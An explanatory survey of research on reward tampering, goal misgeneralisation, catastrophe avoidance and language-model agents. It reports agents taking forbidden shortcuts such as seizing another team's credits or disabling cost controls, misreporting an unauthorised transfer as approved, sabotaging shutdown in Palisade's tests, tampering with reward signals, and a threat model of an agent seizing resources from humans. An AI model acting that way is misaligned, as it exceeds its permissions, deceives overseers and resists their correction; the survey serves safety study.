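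Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning method will reach the optimal policy, but they generally assume that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. Turner objects that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each training episode, there is only about a 1% chance that it presses the button at all in 10,000 episodes. The robot might still press it by accident early on, so Turner says designers should keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing would do to it. That advice is sensible, but his conclusion then depends on designers following it.

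He also rejects the argument that training selects for reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people don't make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with it. If the robot earns reward for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object, training favours going to red objects as much as wanting reward.

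*Two notions of a goal* discusses Turner's claim. It distinguishes the target states an agent steers towards from the success metrics by which learning revises those targets. If learning stops when training ends, the agent only steers towards the targets it already has. If it keeps learning after deployment, as people do, its targets can change while it pursues them. A litter robot that kept learning could start with no interest in reward and later acquire one, if an action it took to get litter happened to bring reward but no litter.

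### When the marks are wrong

Turner's example of the red object assumes that reward and task coincide throughout training, but usually they don't. In another online discussion, a commenter described the steps that connect them: the agent does the task, a person believes it did, the person gives a high reward, and training strengthens the behaviour. People make mistakes, and each mistake favours an agent that does what they will judge successful over one that does the actual task.

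Suppose the laundry robot's microphone is switched off on Sundays, and a small light on the microphone goes out. On Sundays the averse robot earns 8.2 per basket, while a robot that watches the light earns 9.0. Training that includes Sundays therefore works against the aversion. But it doesn't necessarily produce a goal of high reward, since a robot with the habit "use the corridor when the light is off" earns exactly as much as one that has that goal. The same commenter conceded that a policy that aims at reward may do little better than a mixture of rules of thumb, and put the chance that training finds such a policy at about even. Longer and more varied training should make the general goal more useful, since a rule about the light doesn't help when the change in monitoring is a supervisor's absence.

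The opposing side in that discussion thought reward would be a hard goal to learn. A policy sees video or text but usually not its reward, and people find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. It is also unclear what an agent that wants reward would do after training. It might misbehave on purpose to get developers to add the episode to its training data. The reply was that training would remove this tendency, because developers would give the misbehaviour a low reward in any episode they trained on. Training favours behaviour that would earn high reward if the episode were used for training, and an agent can behave that way even when it isn't.

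By 2025 Turner had withdrawn one of his arguments, which was that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That text includes claims that clever AIs always seek reward, and the models may come to apply that description to themselves. Turner now considers an agent that pursues reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

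He says that to prove him wrong, a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and not instructed to maximise reward, would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. He doesn't count a language model copying the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests, because that is an unintended way of producing the output that earns reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a practical reason. Developers can deal with unintended solutions by specifying the reward better, but if an agent manipulates the measurement itself (often called wireheading), they need a design that prevents the agent from controlling its reward signal.

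### The number on the box

Also in 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued almost the opposite of Turner's view in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which tries to maximise it. The agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. It can test which one determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever, regardless of how good the world is.

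Whether the test is worth running depends on the agent's beliefs and how much it values future reward. Suppose the box always shows 0.8, and the agent loses two steps' reward, about 1.6, by running the test. If the camera turns out to determine the reward, the agent gains 0.2 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it should run the test if it gives the camera hypothesis more than about an 8% chance. That threshold falls to about 1% with a discount factor of 0.999 and rises to about 94% with 0.9.

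The paper's argument uses six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. This includes hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts rationally on that.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, here that reward follows the box.
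4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest it is possible to win.

The last two make a curious agent dangerous. The agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or human interference will damage the camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

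Turner and Pope object to the first assumption. They accept that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from, but deny that it must therefore want reward. A defender of their view compared such an agent to a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but declines it because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug.

Cohen answered with a task that seems to require an interest in reward, in which an agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, test ideas about what produces reward, and then produce more of it. Having learned that this works in games, the agent would try it elsewhere. Cohen added that it doesn't matter whether the agent wants reward for its own sake or, say, because it likes winning.

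The example shows that some kinds of training favour agents that study their rewards, but it is weaker evidence that those agents are motivated by reward. Someone who likes winning at chess watches the score closely but doesn't want to win by altering the scoreboard, so they would behave differently from a pure reward maximiser as soon as altering it became possible. Whether a trained agent resembles this player depends on whether it could alter its score in training and whether it was rewarded for doing so.

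The remaining assumptions are easier to break on purpose, and Cohen describes ways to do it. A program that has only seen chessboards may be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess, which would break the third assumption. An agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment. The agent in the sealed room, which counts reward only until the door opens, has little time to benefit from a test. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept such restrictions voluntarily.

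The commenter in 2013 who expected the AI to ask permission also thought that an AI with a reward button could leave on a spaceship with the button, which would be safer than competing for energy. If it stayed, weaker AIs guarding the world's resources might make a takeover too risky to attempt. The AI still ends up with the button if it leaves, but the second suggestion casts doubt on the sixth assumption because the AI might decide against a takeover.

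### Two routes from an action to a reward

The piece of paper is an example of reward tampering. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser, includes a simple case in which an agent moves around a grid and one tile lets it replace every later reward with the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first altered reward would be worth about 4 × 10¹¹ now even if that tile were a thousand steps away. An agent that plans to maximise the rewards it receives would therefore head for the tile and ignore everything else on the grid.

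Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to find such incentives with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world that follows, Θ₂ the reward function installed in the machine at that time, and R₂ the reward. There are two routes from the action to the reward:

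$$A_1\rightarrow S_2\rightarrow R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow R_2$$

An agent can get more reward by changing the world, for instance by putting laundry in the machine, or by changing the reward function so that the same world brings more reward. However capable it becomes, an agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows, in a causal diagram, from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Such a path shows that the goal is possible, but not that the agent has it. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

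Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent is supposed to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. The installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Passing the user corrects it, but the agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

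One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by the function it has now. The present function was in place before the agent acted, so nothing the agent does can change it, and the second route disappears. But a longer route may remain:

$$A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow A_2\rightarrow S_3\rightarrow R_3$$

A new reward function would change the agent's later actions, leading to states that score badly under the present function. An agent that foresees this avoids the user and gathers rocks permanently. The designer can prevent this too by making the agent plan as though its present reward function will govern all its later choices, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the correction.

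In other designs, the agent can anticipate corrections but cannot influence them. The agent can treat what the user tells it as evidence about the function the user intended. Or it can work out which function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximise that function.

| Design | In the grid world | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Switches the settings, collects everything | To tamper |
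| Uses its present function and foresees changes | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | To preserve the function |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes | Gathers diamonds | None |
| Treats corrections as evidence | Visits the user, gathers diamonds | To get more evidence |
| Uses the function a safe policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds | To learn what that function is |

The incentive to get evidence is mostly welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might interrogate the user by force. The results also depend on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

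The laundry robot tampers in a different way when it unplugs the microphone. It leaves the penalty for yelps unchanged but prevents any yelp from being recorded. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, which gets it more reward than moving real ones. The remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that unplugs the microphone still believes it has driven over the dog's tail, so it still expects the penalty. This works only if the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly and the robot has some way to learn what hurts a dog.

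In an earlier proposal, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) also have the agent learn from reward, treating it as evidence about a utility function. They remove the incentive to tamper with the reward by restricting the agent's actions. They define the restriction in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so designers don't have to list the forbidden actions.

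With the microphone unplugged, a robot built to one of these designs can have an explicit objective and still behave much like an averse robot. The designs apply most directly to agents that plan with a reward function their designers have installed. Everitt and colleagues do not address whether a trained network would adopt the intended objective as its own, which Turner and Cohen disagree about. They also leave open how to write a good reward function.

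### Tampering that doesn't pay

Removing the incentive to tamper may not stop a trained agent from doing so, because training does not always find the optimal policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward modelled on bodily needs, with a provable cap on how much an agent could collect by satisfying them. In every setting the researchers checked, the best policy was to solve the task. But in both tasks they tried, agents trained with PPO learned to relieve their needs directly and ended their episodes without solving the task. Agents did worse with a signal they could refill themselves than with no such signal. When the researchers added a modest penalty for refilling it, the agents went back to solving the task.

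The agents tampered with their reward signals, which counts against the hope that trained agents will leave those signals alone. But they lost reward by tampering, so they didn't behave like reward maximisers either. They could have learned to tamper without any goal of high reward, if it was an easy shortcut that gave them a little reward early in training. A laundry robot could learn to unplug its microphone in the same way, if its wheel caught the cable a few times and it got fewer penalties afterwards.

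## How avoidance learned by small agents carries over to new situations

An agent that learns only from penalties has to cause each kind of harm before it can learn to avoid it. A laundry robot, for example, can't learn from a penalty for hurting a dog until it has hurt one. The exception is an agent that can extrapolate from milder cases, as AIXI was meant to do from small punishments near a cliff. *Trial without Error* (2017) concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can't learn a task without causing any catastrophes, because they avoid only the catastrophic actions they have already tried.

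Learning from mistakes may be acceptable when the harm is as minor as a bruised tail. But *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Most methods in this field try every behaviour to see what works, which makes sense only if the agent can recover from all of them.

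Developers can let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, where a robot that needs a hundred falls to learn about stairs can fall without being damaged. They can also have a person watch the agent and block its dangerous actions during early training. Either way, the agent must still avoid the danger later, in places it hasn't seen and with nobody blocking it.

### Lava in unfamiliar rooms

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents that had encountered a danger in simulation would avoid it in new rooms. Each room was a five-by-five grid with a goal worth +1 and a lava square worth −1. In the harder version, the agent saw only the nine squares around it and uncovered the rest by moving. If it reached neither lava nor goal within 50 steps, it got 0.

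The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total reward each action will lead to. It usually took the action with the highest estimate. After training, it attempted each new room once, with no further learning.

The lava was always red and always carried the same penalty, yet the standard agent still walked into it in new rooms, even after training on 1,000 others. A network can perform perfectly in its training rooms by learning what to do in each one, without learning that red squares are bad in general. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar rooms, so variety helps, but agents needed a lot of it to learn to avoid even a very simple danger.

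Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made catastrophes much rarer. In one new room, an agent using a single network would have stepped into the lava, but the average of the nine favoured a safe move. Catastrophes also became much rarer with a "blocker", a separate network trained to recognise actions that lead straight into lava. When the blocker flagged an action, the agent tried its next choice. But with more than 100 training rooms, agents with a blocker solved fewer new rooms than agents without one, possibly because of false alarms.

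Averaging made no significant difference in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained agents on between 10 and 200 levels. They suspect that lava was harder to avoid here because the agent jumps a few steps before it lands in the lava and can't change course in the air.

The rewards may also have contributed. The agent lost 5 points for falling into the lava and 5 for running out of time, although the researchers regarded only the lava as unacceptable. An agent that would otherwise run out of time therefore risked no extra penalty by attempting a reckless jump.

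These networks were tiny by today's standards, and the danger was to the agent itself, which lost its chance to get the coin as well as the 5 points. An agent that injures someone else may have only the penalty to learn from.

### Mistakes that come back

An agent can also stop avoiding a danger it once avoided reliably. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, traced this to the way a DQN learns. The agent trains on random samples from a replay buffer of its recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it adds no new examples of one, and newer experiences gradually replace the old examples. The network keeps changing as it learns about other situations, and its value estimates for the dangerous ones can drift upwards until the agent repeats the mistake.

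A larger penalty doesn't prevent this forgetting, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the example. The penalties calculated for the coffee robot were large enough for an optimal policy, which never forgets. A buffer that keeps every step is not much better, because training rarely samples the falls. If 100 of a million stored steps are falls and the network trains on batches of 32 steps, only about one batch in 300 contains a fall.

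Lipton and colleagues built a simple game in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and earns a reward equal to that position at every step. Each move shifts the player by about 0.01, with some random error, and going past 1 means falling off. The player should climb until it gets close to the edge and then step back. A DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it ended up always moving right, toward the edge. They compare this to a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves.

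Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network F that estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. This network has its own store of dangerous states, taken from the steps just before each catastrophe, and another of safe ones. Half of its training examples come from each store, however rare catastrophes become. The DQN then learns to predict

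$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q is the estimated total reward from there, and λ sets the strength of the fear. (The formula leaves out discounting.) In the hill game λ was 40, so a state with an even chance of leading to a fall lost 20, while a step uphill gained only about 0.01 in reward per step. Agents with this fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

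Lipton and colleagues also trained an ordinary DQN more often on the catastrophic states, but it did no better than before, so remembering catastrophes was not enough by itself. The fear has to begin early enough for the agent to turn back. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, fear that began five steps before the pole fell was sometimes too late, so they made it begin 20 steps before.

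They also proved that the fear reduces the agent's average reward per step by at most λε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, that limit is 0.04. If the job requires the agent to spend 5% of its time near danger, as rescuing climbers might, the limit rises to 2. The agent can earn at most 1 per step, so a limit of 2 guarantees nothing.

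Fear is also a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, fearful agents scored more points than ordinary ones but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest the agents may have been trading lives for points. In *Asteroids*, fearful agents scored more and lost fewer lives.

*Trial without Error* found that a different kind of agent also forgot. After a person stopped blocking its catastrophic actions, penalties made the agent mostly avoid them, but the rate seemed to settle slightly above zero. In *Pong*, a blocker trained with a person's help vetoed another agent's catastrophic actions, but the agent kept attempting about one per hundred episodes. That rate fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning.

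These experiments are about a decade old, but newer methods haven't removed the problem. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) tested an algorithm designed to train agents within safety limits. The algorithm forgot more than PPO combined with elastic weight consolidation, a technique that penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Adding elastic weight consolidation to the safety algorithm reduced its forgetting.

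*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared existing methods for training agents in changing conditions. A simulated robot had to run without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second while it lost and regained legs every million steps. A robot arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug as its tasks changed. The methods generally failed to stay within the safety limits and retain what they had learned under earlier conditions at the same time. Protecting important network weights helped only partly. The tests were lenient because the agents were told when conditions changed and the limits applied only on average.

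### A competent run past the coin

An agent can retain what it learned in training and still do the wrong thing in a new environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles and enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and their key-collecting agents also showed it.

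The reward function correctly gave 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent earned just as much by running there as by looking for the coin. The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles carried over, probably because the obstacles, unlike the coin's position, had varied from level to level.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. But a proxy that works most of the time can persist. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always placed within a region around the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

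It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. One agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more. The experiments used different mazes and objects, so a manufacturer couldn't tell from them whether a robot that has learned to avoid a brown, furry dog will avoid other brown things or other furry things.

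Checking what the agent predicts is also not enough, because its actions may not match its predictions. PPO trains one part of the agent to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave a CoinRun agent a wall it could walk through at the end of the level. The agent's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, but it walked through all 114 times it got there. Ngo and colleagues add that a better understanding of the world can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because an agent with the wrong goal will then plan towards it more competently.

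Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most with one target first and a different one later, and then offered each agent pairs of objects. Most agents had fairly consistent preferences. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often. Features of the first target stayed attractive after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second target.

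This persistence seems to conflict with the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues found. The results may differ because nothing in the second round of training discouraged agents from approaching the first target, whereas the hill game kept rewarding the agent for moving towards the edge. If so, an aversion should last longer when later tasks don't reward the agent for going near what it avoids. But Brown and Young trained agents to approach things, so their results are only indirect evidence of how long an aversion would last.

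A recent method reduces goal misgeneralisation by changing which training levels count most. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level in 10,000, and an agent that ignores it loses 10 reward there. Its average loss is only 0.001 per level, so training for high average reward barely corrects it. But its regret in that level, the gap between the best possible reward and what it gets, is 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent trained to roughly maximise average reward can misgeneralise in this way, while one trained to keep its worst expected regret low cannot. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation of the training levels, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

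### Harm that the outcomes don't reveal

In all these experiments, the designers could recognise the catastrophe when it happened. Often the outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent did any harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define an action as harming someone if that person would have been better off had the agent taken some default action instead. The amount of harm is

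$$h=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\}\right]$$

where U_actual is how well off the person is, U_default is how well off they would have been under the default, and the average is over what might have happened in that case.

Their simplest example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If the people it kills are no more or less likely than others to have survived the disease, these are the results per hundred patients:

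| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent rewarded for each recovery is indifferent between the two treatments because their recovery rates are the same. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills ten people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues build this preference into the agent's objective by subtracting λh from the reward, where h is the harm and λ is the strength of the agent's aversion to it. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

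Taking a little extra off the reward for deaths after treatment 2 seems easier, but it works only while treatment 2 is the harmful one. Suppose the disease changes so that everyone treatment 2 kills would have died anyway, while out of every hundred patients, treatment 1 now kills ten who would have recovered without it. If 80 in a hundred still recover with either treatment, and 50 with none, the agent's data look the same as before. It keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now the harmful one, even after retraining on new data.

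Richens and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for every reward function that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. They assume that the person's preferences depend to some degree on the outcome, and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. Under these assumptions, some shift will make the agent's best policy needlessly harmful, meaning another action would do the person at least as much good on average with less expected harm. They don't show that such a shift is likely or that the extra harm is large.

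An agent that adopts the new objective still needs a correct causal model of the changed disease, which the recovery figures don't supply. Those figures are consistent with treatment 2 killing anywhere from 0 to 20 people per hundred who would otherwise have lived. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, observational data can at least bound a related measure of harm for systems that help human experts make predictions.

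When the causal model is good, the definition separates harm from bad luck. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant managing an investment for Alice, who expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant could make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An agent penalised for variable returns never makes the trade, and if the penalty is large enough, the agent cancels the investment and gives her back $80. An agent sufficiently averse to harming her, with harm measured against leaving her investment alone, makes the trade. An agent only weakly averse to harm multiplies her investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000.

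In a model of doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while giving up only 2% of the benefit.

Like a penalty for every death, the laundry robot's penalty for yelps includes harm the robot didn't cause. The robot loses reward when thunder frightens the dog, so it might earn more by shutting the dog out of the microphone's range. Penalising only the yelps that would not have happened if the robot had stayed in the kitchen would remove that incentive. Krakovna and colleagues use an imaginary twin to make a similar comparison.

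### Caution that survives a change of household

These results suggest that the robot's caution would carry over when the family replaces the dog with a hairless cat only if the manufacturer trained it with many kinds of animals, including quiet ones, and with brown rugs that don't need avoiding. The manufacturer would also need to keep examples of the moments before each accident and continue training the robot on them, and to penalise it for the injuries it causes, since yelps are only a sign of injury.

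No training set covers every situation, so the robot should also be able to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* recommends giving every high-stakes system a designated supervisor it can ask. This also means the agent doesn't have to learn about irreparable harm by trial and error, but it is difficult to get the agent to ask in time.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether disagreement between their five CoinRun agents could serve as a warning. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement about future reward helped to predict a fall into lava one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. One step before the fall, the agent is already in the air, so a supervisor would need some way to keep it from landing in the lava.

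Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun to test agents that were prone to pursue the wrong goal. Asking a supervisor for help consistently improved the agents' results. But agents that decided when to ask based on their internal state asked only after they had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place gave the agent no reason to be uncertain. A laundry robot that has learned to look out only for brown fur could have the same problem with a hairless cat, and drive over its tail without asking for help.

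## What language models do when a harmful step would help

A laundry robot that has encountered only brown, furry dogs may not recognise a hairless cat as something it can hurt. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, has read about hairless cats, theft and blackmail before anyone rewards or penalises it. When it works as an agent, using a computer to complete a task, it can therefore often recognise a harm it has never caused. Researchers have tested whether it then avoids causing that harm, mostly by setting up situations in which the harmful step would be useful.

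### Text first, then reward

Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Many of these documents describe people who lie, cheat or fight for their lives, and some are stories about machines that do the same. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by giving it good answers to imitate and using reinforcement learning to make it favour answers that human raters, or programs trained on their ratings, score highly. An answer that helps someone poison a neighbour gets a low score. Developers also train recent models on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that has to pass tests. These marks can be wrong, because code can pass the tests without solving the problem, as *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) notes.

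Language models are an imperfect test of claims about reward maximisers. Omohundro expected his drives to appear unless somebody counteracted them, and marking down harmful answers is meant to counteract them, so a well-behaved model doesn't refute him. A model that behaves badly may be imitating a character in a story without having reasoned that survival would help it, so its behaviour doesn't prove him right. The model's immediate goal comes largely from its instructions, so a small change of wording can change the goal. The model may also infer that researchers are testing it. There is also no reason to assume that its policy is optimal for the rewards it received in training.

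### Seven jobs with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven routine computer jobs, each with an approved route and a shortcut. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agents had to find it among the policy documents, logs and tools.

| Job | Approved route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a ledger report through an audit | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Draw on a restricted reserve |
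| Keep cloud services within budget | Scale services, ask for an extension | Take another team's credits |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account, ask for priority | Use a more privileged account |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Acknowledge the maintenance and pause if blocked | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Export the work, ask for an extension | Disable the cost controls |
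| Finish analyses before the machine is retired | Ask for an extension, submit with the official tool | Interfere with the shutdown |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

Taking credits and preventing a shutdown are clear examples of the goals Bostrom listed, while some of the other shortcuts are closer to ordinary corner-cutting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested eight versions of each job, running each version three times with each of ten models. A program checked the final state of the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

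| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague rule | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

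In 18 of the 86 runs the rules allowed the shortcut. That leaves 68 in the other 1,260 runs, which is still about 5%.

The agents seem to have taken shortcuts because they were useful. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't. Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, raising the number of times they took the shortcut from 4 to 37. Even then, agents left the shortcut unused in more than four out of five runs. Most of those agents didn't finish the job, so either they hadn't found the shortcut or finishing wasn't their only goal.

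Raising the stakes made no difference, but this is less reassuring because none of the eight versions combined critical stakes with a blocked approved route. Wherever that route was open, agents used it to complete the job in about 96% of runs, so the shortcut added little, however much the job mattered.

Some models took the shortcut far more often than others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The eight models from other companies took it in 2.2% of their runs combined, and two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never did. All ten models faced the same files and rules, so the difference has to come from the models, including how their developers trained them.

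In one version of the budget job, the platform team was still 500 credits short after the permitted savings, and a transfer from another team needed approval from the finance department. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved the credits and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. A review of the 86 cases, done largely by language models, judged that 83 were real shortcuts taken to get the job done. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the limits before it crossed them.

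Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't count this as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. A small follow-up tested a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, using the two Gemini models and the three jobs where shortcuts were most common. When the approved route was blocked, the reminder cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped taking them, but Gemini 3 Flash still did in 4 of its 9 runs.

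These results show agents choosing a means to an assigned end. They don't show whether agents with very different goals would converge on the same means, as Bostrom's thesis claims, or whether reinforcement learning makes such choices more common. A 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, examined the effect of reinforcement learning with a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the benchmark as a narrow test that mixes what models can do with what they tend to do.

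Older evidence does point towards an effect of training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback more often said they would rather avoid shutdown. But saying so involved no trade-off for the models, and raters may have favoured answers that sounded like a person's.

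### A maths quiz with an off switch

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. Without that instruction, it did so in 79. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when they had the instruction.

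Thorstad summarises a later version with thirteen models. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* proposes a more mundane explanation. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task, and that the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they could comply by asking for the next problem. The models also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced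 by a more capable system, although an agent that valued its own survival should have resisted harder.

This is strong evidence against a survival drive in that experiment, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either, but it guards against shutdown so that it can fetch the coffee. A model that blocks a shutdown so that it can finish a quiz is acting on similar reasoning. The clarified prompt makes shutting down part of the task, so blocking the shutdown no longer helps complete it. DeepMind's researchers showed that the designer can remove the incentive by stating the goal properly, at least for a goal as simple as a quiz.

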